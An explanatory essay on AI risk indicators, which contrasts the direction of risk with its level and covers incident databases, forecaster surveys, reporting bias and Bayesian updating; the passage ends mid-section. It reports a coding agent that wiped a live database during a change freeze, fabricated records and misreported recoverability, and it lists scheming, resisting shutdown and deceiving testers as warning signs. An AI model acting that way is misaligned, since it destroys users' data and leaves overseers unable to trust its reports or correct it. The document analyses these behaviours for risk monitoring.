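# Indicators that track the direction of AI risk rather than its level

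## What does it mean to track the direction of a risk and not its level?

AI risk indicators are measurements and observations that people use to judge whether the dangers from artificial intelligence are growing or shrinking. Their sources include companies' tests of new models before release, press reports of accidents and crimes, and forecasting websites. A risk estimate, by contrast, states how large the danger is. A coastal town can measure that the sea is rising by a few millimeters a year while its engineers still disagree about the chance that a storm will top the sea wall. Similarly, the people who build AI risk indicators try to provide useful information even though researchers give very different odds of a catastrophe and have no record of past AI catastrophes that could settle the disagreement.

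### Risk, level and direction

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The US standards agency NIST similarly describes risk in computer security as typically a function of how bad an event's effects would be and how likely the event is.

The level of a risk is how large it is at a given time. Stating it properly requires a specific harm, a probability and a period. A probability given as a single number, such as 5% by 2050, is called a point probability. Safety limits in older industries specify a harm, a probability and a period. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Its example of a limit for AI is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model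 enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The direction of a risk is whether a stated quantity is rising, falling or flat between two times. It can be easier to establish than a level, because a crude measuring method may still show change as long as its errors stay the same from one reading to the next. (Whether they do stay the same is a separate problem, and often a hard one.)

### Indicators, indications and triggers

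An indicator is something observable, defined in advance, whose change people think bears on a risk. An indication is a documented case of someone observing it. The distinction comes from military intelligence. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies it to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. One of the paper's indicators is deception of human operators. A matching indication dates from July 2025, when an AI coding agent wiped a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told the user that the data could not be recovered.

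Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also sort indications into warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the worrying behavior appears only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated cases in products that people use, and Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different products or uses. The scale is ordinal, meaning its steps have an order but no known distance between them. Level 4 is worse than Level 2, but nobody can say that it is twice as bad, or that the step from 1 to 2 adds as much danger as the step from 4 to 5. A move up the scale therefore gives the direction of a risk, but a "warning level" is not a level of risk in the sense above.

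A trigger is an indicator value that requires a response agreed in advance. Campos and colleagues give triggers an "if-then" form: if a model's result on a dangerous task reaches a set value, then the developer's safeguards must meet a matching standard. Without the "then" half, people may learn something from an indicator but are not committed to acting on it.

Indicators also differ in whether they change before the harm occurs (leading) or afterwards (lagging). An AI model's score on a test of finding software flaws is a leading indicator of AI-assisted break-ins, and a count of such break-ins is a lagging one. The score gives people time to act, but only if it is really linked to break-ins. The count doesn't depend on this link because it records harm that has already happened, but for the same reason a lagging indicator comes too late for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

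The same event can be both a lagging and a leading indicator. The wiped database is a lagging sign of damage to one company and may be a leading sign of something larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for dashboards that combine leading indicators beyond computing power and benchmark scores, such as the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete. Many of the most informative figures are internal to AI companies, so the paper also recommends that these companies build their own monitoring models.

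### Direction of what?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In its first year the chatbot holds a million conversations, and in 1,000 of them it gives dangerous advice. The company then improves the model, the service becomes popular, and newspapers take an interest in it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | up fourfold |
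| Conversations with dangerous advice (total harm) | 1,000 | 2,000 | doubled |
| Dangerous advice per conversation (harm per exposure) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | halved |
| Cases in the newspapers (reported harm) | 10 | 60 | up sixfold |

Whether a risk is rising or falling depends on what is measured. If harm per use of a chatbot halves while use quadruples, the company's engineers can truthfully report that the risk has halved, while a hospital treating the victims sees twice as many. Newspaper stories about the harm might increase sixfold, mostly because newspapers are covering it more. Dividing total harm by exposure, the amount of use or contact in which a harm could occur, distinguishes a more dangerous system from a more widely used one. Harm per exposure matters to a patient deciding whether to ask the chatbot one question, but a health minister planning emergency care needs the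 total.

Data on AI incidents can point in both directions at once. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which collects news reports of AI harms, carried a note in December 2026 that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. The second figure is a rate in a sense, but its denominator is news coverage, so it doesn't measure harm per use.

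The severity of the cases also matters. If the 1,000 cases in the first year were mostly mild and the 2,000 in the second included many poisonings, the harm per conversation could have risen even though a smaller share of conversations contained dangerous advice.

Another mistake is possible with events that can happen only once. Suppose the same company keeps an archive of every conversation, and the catastrophe is a leak of the whole archive. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The company expects a hazard rate of 10% in the coming year and 20% in the year after, when it will move the archive to a new system. It will then delete the archive, which ends the danger. The chance of avoiding a leak in both years is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the chance that the leak ever happens is 28%.

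Now the company brings the risky move forward by a year, so the hazard rate becomes 20% in the coming year and 10% in the next. The coming year's risk has doubled, but the chance of getting through both years is still 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of ever having the leak is still 28%. Only the timing has changed, although this may matter a great deal to anyone who was counting on the extra year to prepare. The cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the leak has happened by a given date, can also rise while the hazard rate stays flat. If the company never deletes the archive and the hazard rate stays at 10% a year, the cumulative probability climbs to about 65% after ten years.

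A claim about the direction of a risk must therefore state which quantity is rising or falling. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for countable harms with four slots: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period. For the invented chatbot, the question might be how many of the conversations in which a patient asks about a medicine contain dangerous advice per calendar year. The analyst then estimates exposure separately. For one-off catastrophes, the claim must also specify whether it is about the chance of the event happening in the next year or ever.

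### Four families of AI indicator

The first family consists of capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that should trigger safeguards or other action once an AI model reaches them. The test results come mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and partly from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Risk managers call such a result a key risk indicator, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk nobody can measure directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats benchmarks as the main suitable kind at present. The publishers of these thresholds are mostly AI companies. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and thirteen more developers agreed to publish similar documents around the time of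 a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Outside reviewers grade these documents. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% on whether each of its risk thresholds had a matching requirement for containing the model.

Incident rates use records of things that have gone wrong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and the OECD monitor. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report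 2026* (2026). The OECD monitor automatically gathers news in many languages and finds far more incidents, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. It also lists hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and applies the term broadly. One hazard entry, from December 2, 2026, is a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that those reports need not become public.

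Warning-sign checklists start from a feared outcome and list the behavior that might precede it. They draw on documented cases from laboratory experiments, academic research and products in use, and are published mainly by research institutes. The method comes from the Cold War, when US analysts kept lists of what an enemy would probably do before an attack and watched for missile preparations, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. The AI list by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues has seven entries, including scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing obedient), resisting shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission. They argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority, but they do not estimate the chance, and they take no formal position on which of their warning levels applies today.

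Indices combine several signs into one number or profile. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the *AGI Readiness Index*, which tracks readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The index grew out of a workshop in November 2024, where participants imagined AGI arriving in 2030 and chose what they would ask an oracle about the world just before. The organizers narrowed the answers to eight questions, on subjects such as legislation and incident reporting. *Announcing Indexes* explains that the platform weights forecasts on the questions and combines them on a scale from −100 to 100. The index is therefore based on opinions about the future. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, instead uses public information about laws and institutions to assess how well 24 countries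 are prepared to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators. It warns readers against treating the result as a ranking. Both indices track preparation, which can improve while the danger grows faster.

### What a decision-maker could do with a direction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

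If one respected expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%, a minister mostly learns that experts disagree. The two might still agree that the risk has risen since last year, and even on which tests or incidents show it. That agreement could be enough to justify closer monitoring or trigger a response both had accepted beforehand.

But a direction leaves out size. A yearly risk that rises from one in a million to two in a million has doubled, and so has one that rises from 5% to 10%. An indicator of direction would show both as rising, though the first may deserve only a note in a file and the second could justify stopping a project. What can a decision-maker learn from a direction that they can't learn from a disputed probability, and how much does the missing size matter to the decision?

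## Why not simply estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe?

A probability would show how large the risk is, not just whether it is rising or falling, and many people have published one. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They object to governments using these estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on releasing AI models openly, but they don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. A government owes an explanation to the people its restrictions burden, and a probability doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can show how they reached it.

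### Three ways to reach a probability

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might shift the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties in the forecasts.

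A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model of how the world works, even for an event that nobody has witnessed. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no such theory for AI, because its future depends on technical progress and politics. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's, but this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on loss of control.

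Extrapolation is fragile when no physics supports it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a record of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extends the trend line to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. If the line curved very slightly downward, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

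That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that a forecaster who cannot show a calculation should be trusted because of a good record on other questions. Two forecasters predict events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true chance, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she puts a one-in-a-million event at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

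The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events with a true chance below 1%, and scoring rules barely penalize a forecast of 1% when nothing happens. On the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the better forecaster's expected advantage is less than a millionth of a point, far smaller than the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart, or a hundred million under a logarithmic rule. These figures are so large partly because their two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts. A tournament with a few hundred questions would still be too small to tell them apart.

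They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If most forecasters share a bias, averaging their answers won't remove it.

### How far apart the estimates are

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual researchers' estimates ranging from around 10% to 99.9%. Many are undated, and "doom" can mean extinction to one person and permanent loss of power to another. Survey responses are easier to compare because everyone answers the same question.

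| Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
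| AI experts, 2026 panel, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version of the question. Their mean answer was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was around 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the survey of researchers has a milder form of this selection bias, since worried people may be more willing to reply. The survey's organizers explain in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they hid the topic in the invitation and paid participants. This should reduce the bias in who replies, but not in who becomes an AI researcher.

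The 2022 tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1%. Participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. That counts against unequal knowledge as an explanation for the gap, though *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, then recruited 22 people because they disagreed. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration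 on AI risk*, the concerned group puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group puts it at 0.12%.

The institute's newest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Panelists explain their answers in writing, which partly provides the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 wave. It includes a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

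Panelists also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups therefore think serious harm from AI is likely, and much of the dispute seems to be about how severe a disaster would become. Some panelists wrote that early warning events would prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity died.

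The form of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey of 912 US college graduates that titotal discusses, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The graduates seem unlikely to have had any fixed probability in mind, though trained forecasters may give steadier answers.

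### What numbers are good for

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, for instance when they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible". People interpret words like that very differently, and numbers show where they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. Then AI helps attackers shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

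Her figures contain a mistake. If someone gives the attack a 1% chance and would put the chance of catastrophe after it at one in a thousand, they must already put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the stated figure. But the mistake rather supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

Hickman also argues that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can discount the long-run views of anyone who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run. This can be tested with the 2022 tournament, since 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that numbers did expose errors. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given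 this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that superforecasters deserve more weight than AI experts, if anyone does. However, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero, so the scores could not show whom to believe about 2100.

Probability estimates are also useful for tracking change, and Hickman's evidence for this use is stronger. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast rose from 34% on December 15 to 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, while newspapers ran articles confidently saying that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on February 24. The rise was informative even for a reader who doubted that 45% was exactly right.

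The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) offers a similar comparison for AI. Panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These ratings track opinion about how large AI's impact will be, whether good or bad, and no event like the invasion will soon show whether that opinion moved in the right direction.

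### Does unreliability favor doing nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor call the probability estimates unreliable, but they also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The first reader to comment on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but those policies should arguably also help if it is high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance that we will develop technology within a decade that humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precautions.

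Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. They also warn that an unfounded 1% chance of catastrophe, multiplied by billions of lives, would justify almost any measure. These are fair replies to someone demanding a particular restriction, but they give no reason to think the risk is low. The argument for caution is also incomplete until someone defends the 1%.

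Another commenter pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Even an accurate estimate of 1% could mean that AI is fairly harmless, or that it is very dangerous and governments will react in time. A minister deciding whether to react needs to know which. Forecasters can partly solve this by stating the response they assume. In a study described by MIT Sloan, researchers surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic safeguards, only five remained above 10%.

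### What is lost by rounding

If subjective probabilities were only feelings, rounding them should not make them less accurate. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The paper graded the forecasts with Brier scores, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The paper then moved each forecast to the middle of a broad category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, every forecast above two-thirds became 83%.

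| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 7 of equal width | 2% | 40% |
| 7 matching official US intelligence terms | 0.7% | 6% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so high partly because their errors were small to begin with and partly because a few questions raise the average. Still, reducing their forecasts to two categories raised their error by 142% on the median question, so the finer distinctions clearly carried information. For forecasters as a whole, using seven categories reduced accuracy only slightly.

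The result is less clear for small probabilities. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, and all the medians for AI catastrophe in the earlier table fall inside it. Rounding would turn both 0.38% and 10% into about 7%. Within this category, rounding made superforecasters' scores much worse but slightly improved the median score for all forecasters.

Friedman and colleagues also note that people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and that none looked several years ahead. Every forecast could be scored. The experiment is good evidence that numerical judgments about politics can be informative, but it cannot show whether the difference between estimates of 0.38% and 10% by 2100 reflects any knowledge.

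### What this means for indicators

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are critics of catastrophe probabilities, recommend forecasting observable milestones instead, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because these occur often enough to show who predicts them well. But they are wary of easy milestones. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined human intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would rather measure how using AI changes people's work. An indicator based on this advice would track the effects of AI in real use.

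Defenders of probabilities reply that an observation can't guide action by itself. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a harm costing $1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 0.2%. If an indicator shows that the chance has doubled, the buyer still has to judge whether it is now above 0.2%. A rough judgment is often enough. Two experts who put the chance at 1% and 20% would both buy the safeguard, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

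The 2026 panel's scenarios partly meet both requirements. By 2030, people will be able to observe roughly how fast AI has progressed, and the median expert considers a catastrophe by 2100 five times more likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

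## When can the direction be known if the level cannot?

Steady measurement errors in incident counts can hide the level of a risk but not its direction. But a modest change in those errors can make a falling risk look like a rising one.

### Errors that cancel out

The number of incidents in a database depends on how often a system does harm each time someone uses it, how much people use it, and what share of the harm they report:

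reported incidents = harm per exposure × exposure × share reported

Suppose a database receives 1,000 reports about medical chatbots in one year and 1,800 in the next, while use grows 1.5-fold. If people might report anything from 1% to 50% of the cases, estimates of harm per use can differ by a factor of 50, so the level is unknown. But the analyst can divide the second year's equation by the first year's:

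rise in reports = rise in harm per exposure × rise in exposure × rise in share reported

If people report the same share in both years, the last factor is 1, whatever the share is, and harm per use has risen by a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2. Mengesha and colleagues use this reasoning in their method for classifying trends in AI incidents. They argue that stable biases cancel out between two periods if analysts measure the same way in both.

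Now suppose newspapers became more interested in chatbots, and the share reported rose 1.3-fold, say from 10% to 13%. Harm per use then changed by a factor of 1.8 ÷ (1.5 × 1.3) = 0.92, a fall of about 8%. An analyst who assumed stable reporting would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

The apparent 1.2-fold rise in harm per use is a real rise as long as the share reported rose less than 1.2-fold. The analyst needs a limit on how much the share changed, but doesn't need to know the share itself or that it stayed constant. If the share in the second year was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the old one, harm per use rose by between 9% and 33%. If it could have been anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5 times the old one, harm per use may have fallen by 20% or risen by 50%, so the direction is unknown as well as the level. A mistake about the growth in use has the same effect. The direction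 of a large change is therefore much easier to establish than that of a small one, since a tenfold apparent rise would still be a rise even if the share reported had tripled.

Small counts also make the direction harder to know. With 100 and 180 reports instead of 1,000 and 1,800, luck alone could make a slight fall in harm per use look like a 1.2-fold rise.

### What happened with crime and epidemics

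Crime statistics for England and Wales provide a real example similar to the invented one. Inspectors estimated that the police recorded 67% of the violent offenses they should have recorded in 2014 and 90% in 2021, a 1.34-fold rise. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compares police records with a survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced. For offenses that both sources cover, the two series fell together until 2014. The police count then rose until 2019, while the survey estimate generally kept falling. The ONS attributes this difference mainly to better recording, and notes that the two trends look similar without violent offenses.

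The survey may also be wrong. *Conflicting trends in violent crime* (Francis and Walby, 2025) investigates seven possible reasons for the disagreement and notes that the UK's statistics regulator has at times withdrawn its quality approval from both sources.

The survey's designers also gave up some accuracy about the level of crime to track its direction better. A few victims report very many incidents, which makes the totals jump from year to year, so the ONS caps the number it counts for each victim. In the year to March 2024, the capped estimate was 1.1 million violent offenses and the uncapped one was 2.0 million, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 3.0 million. The capped figure is too low for planning services for victims, but it shows the trend better.

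Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation when they estimate a disease's reproductive number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so it shows a direction even if nobody knows how many people are infected. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, simulated an epidemic in which health services tested only 10% of true cases. The estimates were sound as long as that share stayed constant. When the simulated authorities abruptly changed who could get a test, the estimates were temporarily wrong by up to a factor of two.

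Even when health services observe a constant share of infections, estimates of the reproductive number can look more certain than they are. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that the usual methods calculate error margins as if every infection had been observed.

Public alarm can change the share of cases that are reported, so that share may be least stable when people most want to know whether things are getting worse. In the 2009 swine flu outbreak, cases accumulated for some time before the authorities made announcements and increased surveillance. *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* therefore considers it likely that the share reported rose after the announcements. A widely covered AI accident could have a similar effect, because journalists would look for more cases and users would recognize what had happened to them.

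Other data can sometimes reveal that reporting has changed. Pitzer and colleagues recommend watching the percentage of tests that come back positive, since a sudden change may mean that health services are finding a different share of the cases. But this check fails if only the delay between infection and report changes, because the percentage then stays about the same. For AI harms that are too common or too private for the news, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies, which don't depend on press attention. Determining whether reporting of AI incidents has been stable enough to show a direction requires examining the incident data themselves.

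### What a sign is worth to different readers

An indicator for a catastrophe that has never happened can only serve as evidence for or against a hypothesis. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A reader applies the ratio by converting their probability for the hypothesis into odds and multiplying the odds by the ratio.

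Suppose a company announces that its new model tried to deceive its testers. Two readers think such an announcement is three times as likely if AI is heading for a loss of control as if it isn't, so each triples their odds of that outcome. One had put the chance at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and moves to 3 to 99, or about 3%. The other had put it at 30%, or 30 to 70, and moves to 90 to 70, or about 56%. They still disagree widely about the level, but both now think the danger is greater than before. The first reader still doesn't expect a loss of control, and would regard most signs of this strength as false alarms.

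A third reader also starts at 30% but thinks companies that catch deception and publish it are the ones likely to keep control. This reader therefore considers the announcement half as likely if control is going to fail as if it is going to hold.

| Reader | Chance before | Likelihood ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Worried reader | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Worried reader who is reassured by the announcement | 30% | 1/2 | 18% |

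The second and third readers started with the same probability and moved in opposite directions. People can therefore agree about direction while disagreeing about level, but only if they agree which hypothesis the sign favors. They should settle this before anyone observes the sign, because afterwards each side will be tempted to choose the interpretation that suits it.

Under the rules of probability, if seeing a sign makes a hypothesis more likely, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives an example of people breaking this rule, taken from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. If the accused woman was afraid in prison, her fear was taken as proof of guilt. If she wasn't afraid, that was also taken as proof, because witches were said to put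 on a bold front. Similarly, an analyst who is alarmed when a model deceives its testers, and equally alarmed when it doesn't because it must be hiding something, isn't using the test as an indicator. A clean result may be only slightly reassuring, especially if the model could recognize the test, but it can't also be a reason for alarm.

### Why a threshold crossed on schedule is little news

Yudkowsky's essay is named after the more general rule that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by the chance of ending up there. So someone who expects on average to be more worried next year already has a reason to be more worried today.

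Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies this rule to people who become more worried each time a company releases a better model. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks many of them could have predicted the improvement and should have worried earlier. He admits to the same mistake. In an earlier report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%, which implies only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

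The rule does let people predict which way they will change their minds. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise 8 points, to 50%, but it may fall 32 points, to 10%. Because 0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32, the average change is zero.

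This also limits the chance a person should give to a large rise in their own estimate of the risk. They should think there is at most a 1 in 2 chance that it will later double, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will rise tenfold, because otherwise the average of their possible later estimates would exceed their present one. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore be at least 90% confident that their estimate will never reach 10%.

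A person can have good reason to expect to become more worried about AI for a while. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a passenger on a river boat. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, and the chance of death will then rise to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks that very advanced AI is likely, and that it would carry a small risk, should expect to worry a little more as progress continues. The missing sign alone would not explain a rise from 8% to 50%.

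These rules apply to a person's probability that an event will ever happen, but the hazard rate can rise on a schedule that everyone knows. Someone planning a long drive at three o'clock knows at noon that the chance of a crash in the next hour will be higher at three. The chance of a crash at some point that day barely changes between noon and three. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the reverse can also happen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year for the next 24 years and zero afterwards, the hazard rate stays flat throughout that period, but the chance that the catastrophe ever happens falls from about 21% today to 13% after ten safe years.

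When an AI model reaches a capability threshold on the expected date, the danger in the coming year has increased, which may be a good reason to switch on safeguards. But because the result was expected, it gives little reason to change one's mind about how AI will turn out. Suppose researchers choose a difficult biology test and give AI a 95% chance of passing it by December if the world is on a dangerous path, and 85% if it is on a safer one. Someone who initially puts the chance of the dangerous path at 30% would raise it only to 32% if AI passes, but lower it to 12.5% if AI fails.

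An indicator needs an expected path, written down in advance, to compare the result with. A chart showing only that a test score has risen doesn't show whether it rose faster than expected. AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was strong evidence that progress was faster than expected, because superforecasters had thought it very unlikely. It was evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe only to the extent that fast progress makes catastrophe more likely.

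Indicators based on people's opinions can also move for reasons other than new evidence. A probability that keeps swinging between 20% and 30% probably reflects passing moods more than evidence. Another reader of the essay calculated that a rational person's estimate has at most a half-percent chance of swinging up and down like this ten times. A steady rise can be misleading too. Carlsmith advises people who find that their old estimate was wrong to correct it at once, even if this makes them look inconsistent. This is sensible for an individual, but it means that a panel's average can rise because its members corrected an old mistake, with no new evidence and no change in the danger.

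### Steps with an order but no size

Many AI indicators use ordered steps, such as the warning levels from 0 to 5 for loss of control. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, calls a scale ordinal if it works just as well when someone replaces its numbers with any others in the same order. A behavior that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 has gone up under any such numbering, provided that people keep applying the levels in the same way.

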